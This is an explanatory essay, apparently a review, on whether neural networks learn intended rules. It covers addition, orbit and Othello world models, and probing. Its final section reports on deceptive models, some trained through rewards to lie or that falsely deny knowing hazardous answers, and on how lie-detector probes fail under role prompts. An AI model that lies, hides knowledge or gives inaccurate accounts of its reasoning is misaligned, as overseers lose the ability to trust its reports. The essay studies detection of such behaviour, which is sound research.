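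When a network has too many possible inputs to test them all, an explanation of how it works might replace an exhaustive check. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that uses such an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. Gross and colleagues tested the method on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. More faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees, but small, patternless errors accumulated and were hard to bound.

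In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to networks that combine two reorderings of five objects. There are 120 reorderings and so 14,400 pairs. Their program builds an idealised network from the explanation, then calculates how far the right answer leads in that network and the most the real network's outputs can differ from it. If the lead is too large for that difference to overturn, the real network's answer must be right. A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. The program ran three times as fast as trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from earlier explanations alone for the same task.

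*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves error bounds for the main nonlinear layer of a Pizza network without testing every pair of inputs. It shows that the layer approximates the area under a curve, with each unit contributing one rectangle. The bounds don't prove the accuracy of the whole network.

Networks can be certified as exact on larger domains when their weights are written rather than trained. *Spec2Weights* (2026) describes small networks whose weights a language model writes from a specification. It certifies 12 of 15 networks as exact, some on domains of up to 10¹⁶ inputs. The certificates also show where a network stops being exact; for example, one that finds shortest paths is correct only when the distance is at most 4,096. Trained networks are harder to certify because their weights usually only approximate the method that researchers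 find in them.

### Does a compact circuit amount to understanding?

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the grokked network has a form of understanding. They start from the view, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. On their account, a model reaches "principled understanding" when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. The rotation circuit qualifies because one mechanism produces all the sums, including ones missing from the training data, and because the trigonometric identities it relies on are true.

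Beckmann and Queloz don't count every compact and general circuit as principled understanding. An induction head, for example, continues repeated patterns, so if "Michael Jordan" has appeared earlier in a text, it predicts "Jordan" after the next "Michael". It works for any pair of words, but they exclude it because it doesn't connect any facts. They also call the addition network's understanding "crystallised" because it stays fixed once training ends. They treat "fluid" understanding, which would mean working out a new principle while answering, as a separate question.

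Their criterion distinguishes a method from a table of memorised answers, but it doesn't show that the method is the intended one. The small quus network described earlier is also compact, connects all its answers with one formula, and gives the correct value of quus for pairs nobody has tried. It may therefore have principled understanding, but of quus rather than addition. For addition modulo 113, testing every pair rules out such a mismatch.

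### How language models add

Nobody can test a network on every case of ordinary addition. Beckmann and Queloz describe how the language model Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates the sum at about 92, while others determine that it ends in 5 and, more precisely, in 95. Together they give 95. The estimate and the last digit would be enough here, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

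Researchers describe such mechanisms in different ways. Tianyi Zhou and colleagues (2024) emphasise Fourier features, which are waves like those in the modular network. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) explain in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that these features encode a number by its remainders when divided by 2, 5, 10 or 100. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues (2026) report that Llama, a family of open models, uses base-10 addition even to reason about cyclic concepts. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2025) conclude that models rely on a "bag of heuristics" spread over many sets of neurons rather than a general algorithm.

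These accounts are partly compatible. A wave that repeats every ten numbers encodes the last digit, so "Fourier features" and "base-10 structure" can describe the same thing. Nikankin's claim is about how the model combines such pieces, which matters for long sums. An estimate and a last digit are enough to find the answer only if the estimate is off by less than 5. If a model has only the first three and last two digits of a 30-digit sum, 25 digits are still missing. Finding them requires a method that works through the columns and carries, however many there are.

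### Sums longer than those in training

Barman and colleagues connect this problem directly to Kripke. They argue that a model's training data, as a finite record of use, can't establish how the model will extend a rule. Testing the model on a new kind of input only adds more cases to the record. They therefore think good benchmark scores, even on unfamiliar data, don't show that a model has learned the rule. They expect a model that has learned addition to cope with longer numbers, or at least to get worse gradually, whereas a model that has learned patterns tied to its training data should collapse.

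To test this, they trained several small open models on 50,000 sums each and then gave them longer numbers. An answer counted only if every digit was right. In some runs they added features that encode each number's value, or position markers that help the model line up the columns:

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
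| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with number features | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with position markers | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

In the ordinary Llama model, a probe recovered the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Training with number features raised this to 84.8%, but the model still failed on longer sums.

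Barman and colleagues also tested larger general-purpose models on 214 pairs of school word problems. In one pair, a woman collects eggs, eats some, bakes with some and sells the rest, while a laboratory makes ceramic blanks, uses some for tests and calibration, and sells the rest. The model had to write a general formula for the first problem, in this case (a − b − c)d, and then apply that formula to the numbers in the second. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, got 86.9% of the second problems right. When the researchers increased the largest number in each problem to 13 digits, its score fell to 43.5%, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 59.3% to 2.3%.

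The drop is weak evidence about whether the models can form a general rule. Of the 191 problems for which Qwen3-32B had written a correct formula, it solved 181 with the original numbers and 90 with the large ones. When the researchers gave it the large-number problems with the same list of values for the variables but no formula, its accuracy was 45.3%. It did about equally badly with or without the formula, so arithmetic errors probably caused the drop.

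In another experiment, the researchers wrote out the rule for column addition in the prompt. The model had to add the last digits and any carry, write down one digit of the result, remove the last digits, and repeat. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero. The written rule still helped Qwen3-32B with long numbers. Without it, the model scored 26% at 35 digits when asked for the answer alone and 14% when asked for a brief step-by-step calculation.

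The steps the network wrote often had little to do with its answers. For 55,900 + 40,560, its steps led to 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Across all lengths, it removed the last digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time but got the new carry right only 49.4% of the time, about as good as always writing the same carry. Barman and colleagues say that it properly derived only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums, although their appendix reports no fully correct derivations. On either count, the network reached most of these correct answers by a process other than the one it wrote down.

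### Missing a rule or making mistakes with it

People who know how to add also get long sums wrong. Linguists distinguish competence, which is knowledge of a rule, from performance, which also depends on memory and attention. A model might likewise have a procedure for addition and carry it out unreliably.

How accuracy falls as sums get longer is some evidence of whether a network has learned addition. If someone makes a mistake in each column with probability e, independently of the other columns, the chance of getting an n-column sum right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With one mistake per hundred columns, that is 95% for five digits and 70% for 35. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right, which is about two mistakes per hundred columns. At that rate, it would get 0.9⁷, or 48%, of 35-digit sums right. It got 39%, not far below. The same calculation predicts 25% for Llama-3.1-70B, but it got none right.

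The small Llama model's collapse looks quite different. The model scored 94% on numbers of up to 15 digits, but 0.1% on numbers with one or two more digits. At a constant error rate, it would still have scored around 90% on the longer numbers, so occasional mistakes can't explain the drop. Something the model relied on stopped working just beyond the lengths it was trained on.

Failing suddenly on longer sums still doesn't show that the network had no procedure for adding. As Barman and colleagues acknowledge, longer sums test whether a model can represent longer numbers as well as whether it can add them. A person who could read only the first 15 digits of a number would fail just as suddenly, however well she could carry. The improvement with position markers suggests that keeping track of columns is part of the problem. But the researchers retrained the model with those markers, so it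 may have learned a different procedure.

A gradual decline in scores also doesn't show that a model is adding column by column. Qwen3-32B's scores fit the error-rate calculation fairly well, yet the carries it wrote down were mostly useless. A more direct test would be to look inside the network for activations that represent a carry. If changing them in one column changed the next digit by one, and this also worked in columns beyond the training range, that would be good evidence that the network had learned a general procedure. Davies's idea of a causal common factor requires this kind of evidence.

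Barman and colleagues are right that success at familiar lengths doesn't show what a model will do with longer numbers, and their experiments give clear examples. But Kripke's argument can't support the further conclusion that models lack the rule, because it applies to people as well as models, and to wrong answers as well as right ones. If a finite record of right answers doesn't establish that someone means addition, a record of wrong ones doesn't establish that she means something else, since she may have made mistakes. The tests of formulas and written rules are finite too. Barman and colleagues reply that people, unlike a model taking a benchmark, belong to a community that keeps correcting them. That may explain why 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57, but they accept that it doesn't explain what enables anyone to produce it.

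These experiments also cover only open models of up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers turned off Qwen's extended reasoning mode in the word-problem and column-addition tests, and they gave the models no tools. They note that tools might let models handle longer sums, but they regard tools as adding structure that finite use doesn't provide. The results therefore apply to these models under those conditions and don't establish a limit on what current frontier systems can do.

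A model that can run code can use a program to compute a 35-digit sum exactly. The model still has to recognise that the problem calls for addition and copy both numbers correctly, so a right answer is evidence that it can do those things, but not that the network itself can carry digits. This may not matter to an engineer who only needs correct sums, provided the model uses the program whenever a sum is too long for it to do alone.

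## Does accurate prediction show that a network has learned the process behind the data?

In 1609 Johannes Kepler published his discovery that Mars travels round the sun in an ellipse. Astronomers who knew a planet's ellipse, and how its speed varies along it, could predict its position years ahead. In 1687 Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force. The sun and a planet attract each other with strength

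F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For a lone planet, both methods predict the same path. They differ when something disturbs the orbit. If a comet passes close to Jupiter, Jupiter's pull sends it onto a new path, which an astronomer can calculate from the force law but not by continuing the old ellipse.

A network that accurately predicts undisturbed orbits might therefore use either method, or something cruder. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes two hypothetical networks that predict where Mars will appear in the sky without needing a law of force. One fits smooth curves to the recorded angles. The other calculates where Earth and Mars are on their orbits and converts the result into angles.

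### World models and states

Researchers often ask whether a network has a "world model", but they use the term in several ways. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives a testable definition, in which a world model is a set of possible states and a mapping φ that assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. For orbits, x is the record of positions so far, and the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. For a board game, x is the list of moves and the state is the resulting board.

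A set of examples is consistent with a world model if each output y depends only on the state φ(x) of its input x, so that y = g(φ(x)) for some function g. Two games that reach the same board by different moves must then have the same output. The force on a planet is one possible g.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues test whether a network has learned a world model by examining how it learns new tasks. They call this an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations as an ordinary probe does. Any learner that does better than chance has an inductive bias, and a network that has learned the world model should be biased towards functions of the state.

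When there are finitely many states, the researchers label each one 0 or 1 by coin toss. They fine-tune the network, or train it further, on 100 inputs with these labels, then record its predictions for other inputs. They repeat this 100 times, each time starting from the original network with new random labels. Since the labels are random, a state missing from the examples has no right answer, so the researchers check whether the predictions depend on the inputs' states.

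Suppose inputs x₁ and x₂ share state A, while x₃ and x₄ share state B. After fine-tuning on two different datasets, a network makes these predictions:

| | x₁ (state A) | x₂ (state A) | x₃ (state B) | x₄ (state B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first dataset | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the second dataset | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first measure, *respecting state*, is the share of same-state pairs that get the same prediction. There are two such pairs, x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄. Both match after the first dataset and one matches after the second, so the score is 3/4 = 0.75.

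The second measure, *distinguishing state*, is the share of different-state pairs that get different predictions. All four such pairs get different predictions after the first dataset. After the second, x₁ still gets a different prediction from x₃ and x₄, but x₂ doesn't, so the score across both datasets is 6/8 = 0.75. Both measures are necessary because a network that always answers 0 would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

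When a coin toss decides each state's label, two different states get the same label half the time, so even an ideal learner would have a raw distinguishing score of only about 0.5. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

### Predicting orbits without the force

For the orbital experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets. They recorded positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the average distance from Earth to the sun), and gave each bin its own symbol, or token. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next token.

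The network's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in new solar systems. For a planet's next position, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network on functions of the true state. It often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states. They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples. They scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses. The network only had to find the direction of the sun and how the planet's distance compared with its closest approach, but its predictions were poor.

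Next they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so the positions can't reveal it. To get round this, the researchers included two force values from each test orbit in the training examples. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and three of the five left out distance altogether. One was

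F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))

If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, which never exceeds 0.001 in these data, this formula is nearly constant. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when a simple learner had access to the true states.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. The formulas show that no short law fits the network's predictions, but not that it contains five separate laws.

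A smaller test gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them. The prompt didn't mention force. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor. All three could state Newton's law, so being able to state a law doesn't guarantee recognising when it applies.

### A line of squares and a game of Othello

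The second experiment used a simpler world, a line of up to five positions. The input was a sequence of moves (left, right or stay), and the state was the current position. The third experiment used Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and turn over any opposing discs they trap between their own. A move is legal only if it turns over at least one disc, so the legal moves depend on the whole board.

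Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next move. On the five-position line, every network's top prediction was always legal. In Othello, the transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time. The table compares these pretrained networks with networks that started from random weights before learning the random labels. An LSTM is an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a running memory.

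| Task and network | Respecting state: from random weights | Respecting state: pretrained | Distinguishing state: from random weights | Distinguishing state: pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Line, LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Othello, transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Othello, LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In Othello, pretraining made all five kinds of network worse at distinguishing boards. The likely reason, Vafa and colleagues found, is that different boards can have the same legal moves, and a network that only has to predict legal moves doesn't need to tell those boards apart. The pretrained transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 when the legal moves differed. When the researchers fine-tuned another network to draw the board, it often got discs wrong but still produced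 a board with the correct legal moves.

However, pretraining helped with some new tasks. The researchers trained transformers to predict whether a position had more black or white discs. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The pretrained transformer must have learned something useful about the board, even though it did badly with random labels.

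### How an Othello network can encode the board and not rely on it

Earlier studies had found that Othello networks represent the board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), a nonlinear probe could read the state of each square from the activations of a network trained only on lists of moves, while linear probes did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the linear probes had been trained on the wrong labels. The network encodes a disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe for colour can't use one fixed direction. With the new labels, linear probes were highly accurate.

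Others have repeated the finding in different networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a linear board encoding even in a one-layer transformer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) finds more support for the claim across seven families of language model.

The networks also use the encoding. When researchers push the activations for an empty square towards "mine", the network predicts moves that would be legal if the player had a disc there (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates the board and then works out the legal moves from it.

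These findings are compatible with the low scores because they concern a different task. The interventions show that a network uses the board to predict legal moves, while the inductive bias probe tests whether it still uses the board when it learns something else from 100 examples. The activations may also contain the order of the moves or a rough list of legal ones, and fine-tuning can build the new answers from any of these. Similarly, the final layer of the toy network for coloured shapes could rely on either shape or colour when both were present.

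High accuracy on single squares can also hide errors in the whole board. If a network encoded each of the 64 squares correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would encode the entire board correctly only about 53% of the time (0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53).

### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued in *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026) that the orbital transformer failed because of three design choices Vafa and colleagues had made.

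The first was the use of bins to represent position. Each bin's token starts as a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that the best linear prediction of position from its learned lists explained only 86% of the variation. A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud, which makes it hard to compute distances, let alone a force that depends on them. They therefore gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

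This made a second problem worse. When a network predicts many steps ahead, it uses its own predictions as inputs, and small errors build up until the predicted planet crashes into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to recover from errors. With this change, networks that used ordinary numbers predicted better than those that used bins.

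The transformers still didn't learn forces as well as ellipses. When a transformer was given the past 100 positions, its activations encoded the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but forces less well (about 0.9). So the third change was to limit the input to the last two positions. R² then rose to about 0.999 for forces and fell to 0.9 for the ellipse.

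A short calculation explains why two positions are enough. For a small time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + a·Δt²

where a is the planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by its mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network that sees only two positions has no long arc to which it could fit an ellipse. To predict accurately, it has to work out the bend.

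The same formula shows another problem with the original data. Earth's path bends by about 0.0145 AU over a week, which is roughly the width of one bin (0.0143 AU). For a planet 30 times as far from the sun, the bend is 900 times smaller. Three neighbouring weekly positions therefore give very little information about the force, so a network has to combine many of them, and fitting an ellipse is a good way to do that.

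### Learned from data or built in?

Liu and colleagues say that their design choices contain little knowledge of the law. This is true of its exact form, since they didn't specify that the force falls with the square of the distance. But they chose two positions because they knew that in Newtonian mechanics the next state depends only on the current position and the one before it. They also simplified the problem by fixing the sun in the centre and giving it the same mass in every example. Vafa and colleagues had varied the sun's mass, which can't be worked out from two positions, because a planet with the same position and velocity follows a more sharply curved path round a heavier star.

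The network thus learned how force depends on distance, while the researchers supplied the kind of law to look for. Someone who didn't already know the answer might have chosen differently, because the networks that saw 100 positions, which used Kepler's method, predicted distant future positions more accurately.

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu accepts that several world models can fit a single task equally well. He suggests training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones, where continuing an ellipse fails. Those systems would provide inputs on which the models' predictions differ, so the data would do more to select the force law.

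Liu and colleagues used linear probes, so their results don't show whether their networks would do better on the inductive bias probe. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the original. They kept the 7,000 bins, fine-tuned several transformers on 25 force values per orbit, and compared the predicted directions with the true ones. A score of 1 means the predicted direction matches the true one, and 0 means the two are perpendicular. An ordinary transformer averaged 0.34. A transformer that used positions relative to the star and had an extra training objective about how its activations change over time averaged 0.54.

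That result comes from a single pretraining run, and even 0.54 is poor, because the force always points at the star and the data include the star's position. A comparison between networks is more informative. Another design had less than half the error of the best force-finding network when predicting ordinary orbits, but it did worse on force direction.

### Is fine-tuning a fair test?

Fine-tuning changes the network being tested, and Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this can destroy the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbital set-up and trained a linear probe to read the force from the original network's activations, without changing the network's weights. On 50 unfamiliar test sets, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After they fine-tuned all the weights to predict force,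 the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning also weakened the encoding of speed and distance in the deeper layers.

The comparison probably exaggerates the damage. Internò and colleagues fine-tuned with steps five times the size Vafa and colleagues had found to work best. Their fine-tuning examples all had a star of the same mass, whereas the probe's examples came from the more varied pretraining data. The formula they recovered from the probe also matched Newton's only roughly, since it contained an inverse-square term plus a leftover part.

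Nor does reading the force from activations show that the network uses Newton's method. Rearranging the formula for the next position gives

a ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position)/Δt²

If a network's activations contain the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one, a linear probe can recover the acceleration from them, even if the network predicted that position by continuing an ellipse. This may be why the forces reached 0.9 in the networks that had learned ellipses.

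Fine-tuning can also make the original network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted simulated supernovae badly. Linear probes for the explosion's energy reached correlations of only about 0.2, but fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. The network had learned something from the new examples that linear probes had not detected before fine-tuning.

Whether the test is fair depends on what someone wants to know. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning procedure that takes in a dataset and returns a function. The test suits a scientist who plans to adapt an orbit predictor to new problems, because it measures how the network behaves after fine-tuning, including any damage fine-tuning does. But a poor score doesn't show what the original network computed when it predicted orbits. To find that out, researchers could leave its weights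 unchanged and alter the activations that seem to encode force. If the network uses those activations as Newton's method requires, increasing the encoded force should bend the next predicted step more sharply towards the sun.

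## If a probe can read a concept, has the network learned that concept?

A linear probe that recovers force from an orbit predictor's activations may be computing it from the positions stored there, even if the network never uses a force. Similar doubts apply to every probe, because a probe is itself a very small trained network. It is trained on finitely many labelled examples, and it may learn a shortcut that fits them as well as the intended concept does.

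### The formula

A typical probe takes the activations a₁, a₂, … from one layer and computes

p = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The output p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the concept applies. It is 0.5 when z is 0 and about 0.88 when z is 2. Training the probe adjusts the coefficients w and the constant b to make the average of ln(1 + e^(−yz)) small, where y is +1 for examples of the concept and −1 for the rest. The studied network's weights stay fixed. The coefficients define a direction in activation space, which researchers call a "truth direction" when the labels are "true" and "false".

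A probe often has more coefficients than training examples. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained truth probes on 1,600 statements, using the open model Llama 3.3 70B, which has 8,192 activations per layer. Unless some of the 1,600 lists of activations are combinations of others, a probe can fit any labels, even ones chosen by coin toss, and infinitely many directions fit the real labels.

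### Control tasks

Comparing a probe with one trained on random labels goes back to Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag.

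Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its parts-of-speech score is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe could have memorised most of the answers.

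Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second. They may have been more accurate on the first layer because it makes individual words easier to identify.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is just to memorise each word's tag.

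Control tasks only detect memorisation, which is a more serious limitation for this question. A shape probe trained only on red squares and blue circles can be highly selective and still be reading colour.

### Truth and its companions

Truth is a hard but useful concept to probe for. If a probe could read from a language model's activations whether the model represents its own statement as false, it could catch lies that can't be detected from the text alone. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that true and false statements separate along a direction in activation space, and many lie detectors have followed.

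Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why training data for such a probe will almost always be ambiguous. The statements need undisputed labels, so researchers choose facts like "Paris is the capital of France". For these statements, being true coincides with being easy to verify online and being accepted by scientists. Nobody can confidently label the claims that would separate these properties, such as claims about free will or the future of the economy.

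Some properties that correlate with truth are easier to separate from it. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that were trained without negated sentences and were over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

Most later studies report AUROC, which the pneumonia study called AUC. Here it is the share of true–false pairs in which the probe gives the true statement the higher score. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An AUROC of 0 means that every pair is in the wrong order, so reversing the probe would put them all in the right order. An AUROC near 0 is therefore evidence that the activations carry relevant information.

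Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how easy it is to misread a probe's score. In a simple game, the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If researchers train a truth probe only on conversations with allies, its labels match both the true bit and the answer the game requires. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of x for the true bit has an AUROC of 1 − x for the required answer.

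Jayabahu tested this on a version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival. At the final layer, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. Someone might conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. But a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. (It had about twice as many training examples, and since the prompt states the bit, it may only have read a stored copy.)

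More testing with allies wouldn't have exposed the problem. In another model, two probes were perfect on new conversations with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

### Eight lie detectors meet a flat-earther

The broadest test so far is *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). Three open models each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in one of 15 roles that reject the relevant facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. This produced 8,916 responses. The researchers kept only questions that the models got right as assistants and wrong in the role, and counted the answers given in the role as lies.

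The researchers tested eight earlier probes and a version of one that they adapted to chat. On Llama 3.3 70B, most scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every lie followed a role prompt and every honest answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could do well by detecting the prompt, just as the pneumonia network could by detecting the hospital. To remove this difference, the researchers placed both answers after the same role prompt. The score of a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. When both answers followed the assistant prompt instead, it scored 0.991, so the drop was not simply caused by giving the model words it hadn't chosen.

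With a shared role prompt, the true answer is also the less likely one and the one that disobeys the prompt. To find out what the probes were tracking, von Klinski and colleagues built three further tests, each of which sets truth against one other property:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz in which wrong answers earn points. After 16 rounds, nearly all answered wrongly, it is more likely to give the wrong answer to the next question than the right one.
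- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The right answer to 7 + 6 appears as (13), which breaks the instruction, and the wrong one as [11], which follows it.

The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with each probe described by its training data:

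| Training data | Separate prompts | Same role prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Facts after orders to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
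| Stories where a character has a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
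| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. All but one scored below chance on the compliance test, and the remaining probe got every pair backwards on the persona belief test. These probes seem to have learned something close to "the model is doing as it was told", which goes along with telling the truth in ordinary conversation.

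The new probe is linear, like most of the others. Its training data include the simple statements from the second row of the table, plus questions with prompts that require a wrong answer. For example, the instruction is always to answer "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. Both "Yes" and "No" appear as replies, with "Yes" labelled as honest. In part of the training data, the true answer therefore differs from both the required answer and the likely one.

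The new probe's perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, since the researchers chose the training data to break those links. The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 with a shared role prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no such roles. Results were weaker on Gemma 3 27B, averaging 0.900 and only 0.693 for the wizard. Fictional roles were the hardest for the new probe on all three models. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three special tests but only 0.171 with a shared role prompt, so these tests don't cover everything that can mislead a probe.

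A probe can also respond to wording instead of the concept it is meant to detect. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied models that deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, even though tests had shown that they knew the answers. One standard probe scored 0.12 on these lies. The study also tried directions built from role-play, calculated by subtracting a model's average activations in honest roles from its average in deceptive ones. Adding roles that falsely deny knowledge improved the scores, but mainly because the new direction responded to phrases like "I do not know", whether or not they were true. When lies and honest denials used the same words, the main role-play directions did no better than random ones on two of the four models.

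Al Zami and colleagues then held the words constant by placing the same scripted denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. They took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. It may still reflect differences between the questions rather than lying, because a classifier could use the text of the questions to distinguish the two sets 95% of the time.

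### One truth direction or many?

If probes fail on new material, models may have no general truth feature. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to separate a model's correct answers from its mistakes on seven datasets, ranging from trivia to biology and school mathematics. They then compared the probes' directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most cosines were below 0.5, though the cosine between the probes for two trivia datasets was above 0.7. When the researchers forced each probe to rely on only a few activations, probes for different datasets used almost entirely different ones. Probes trained on six datasets also did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on it directly.

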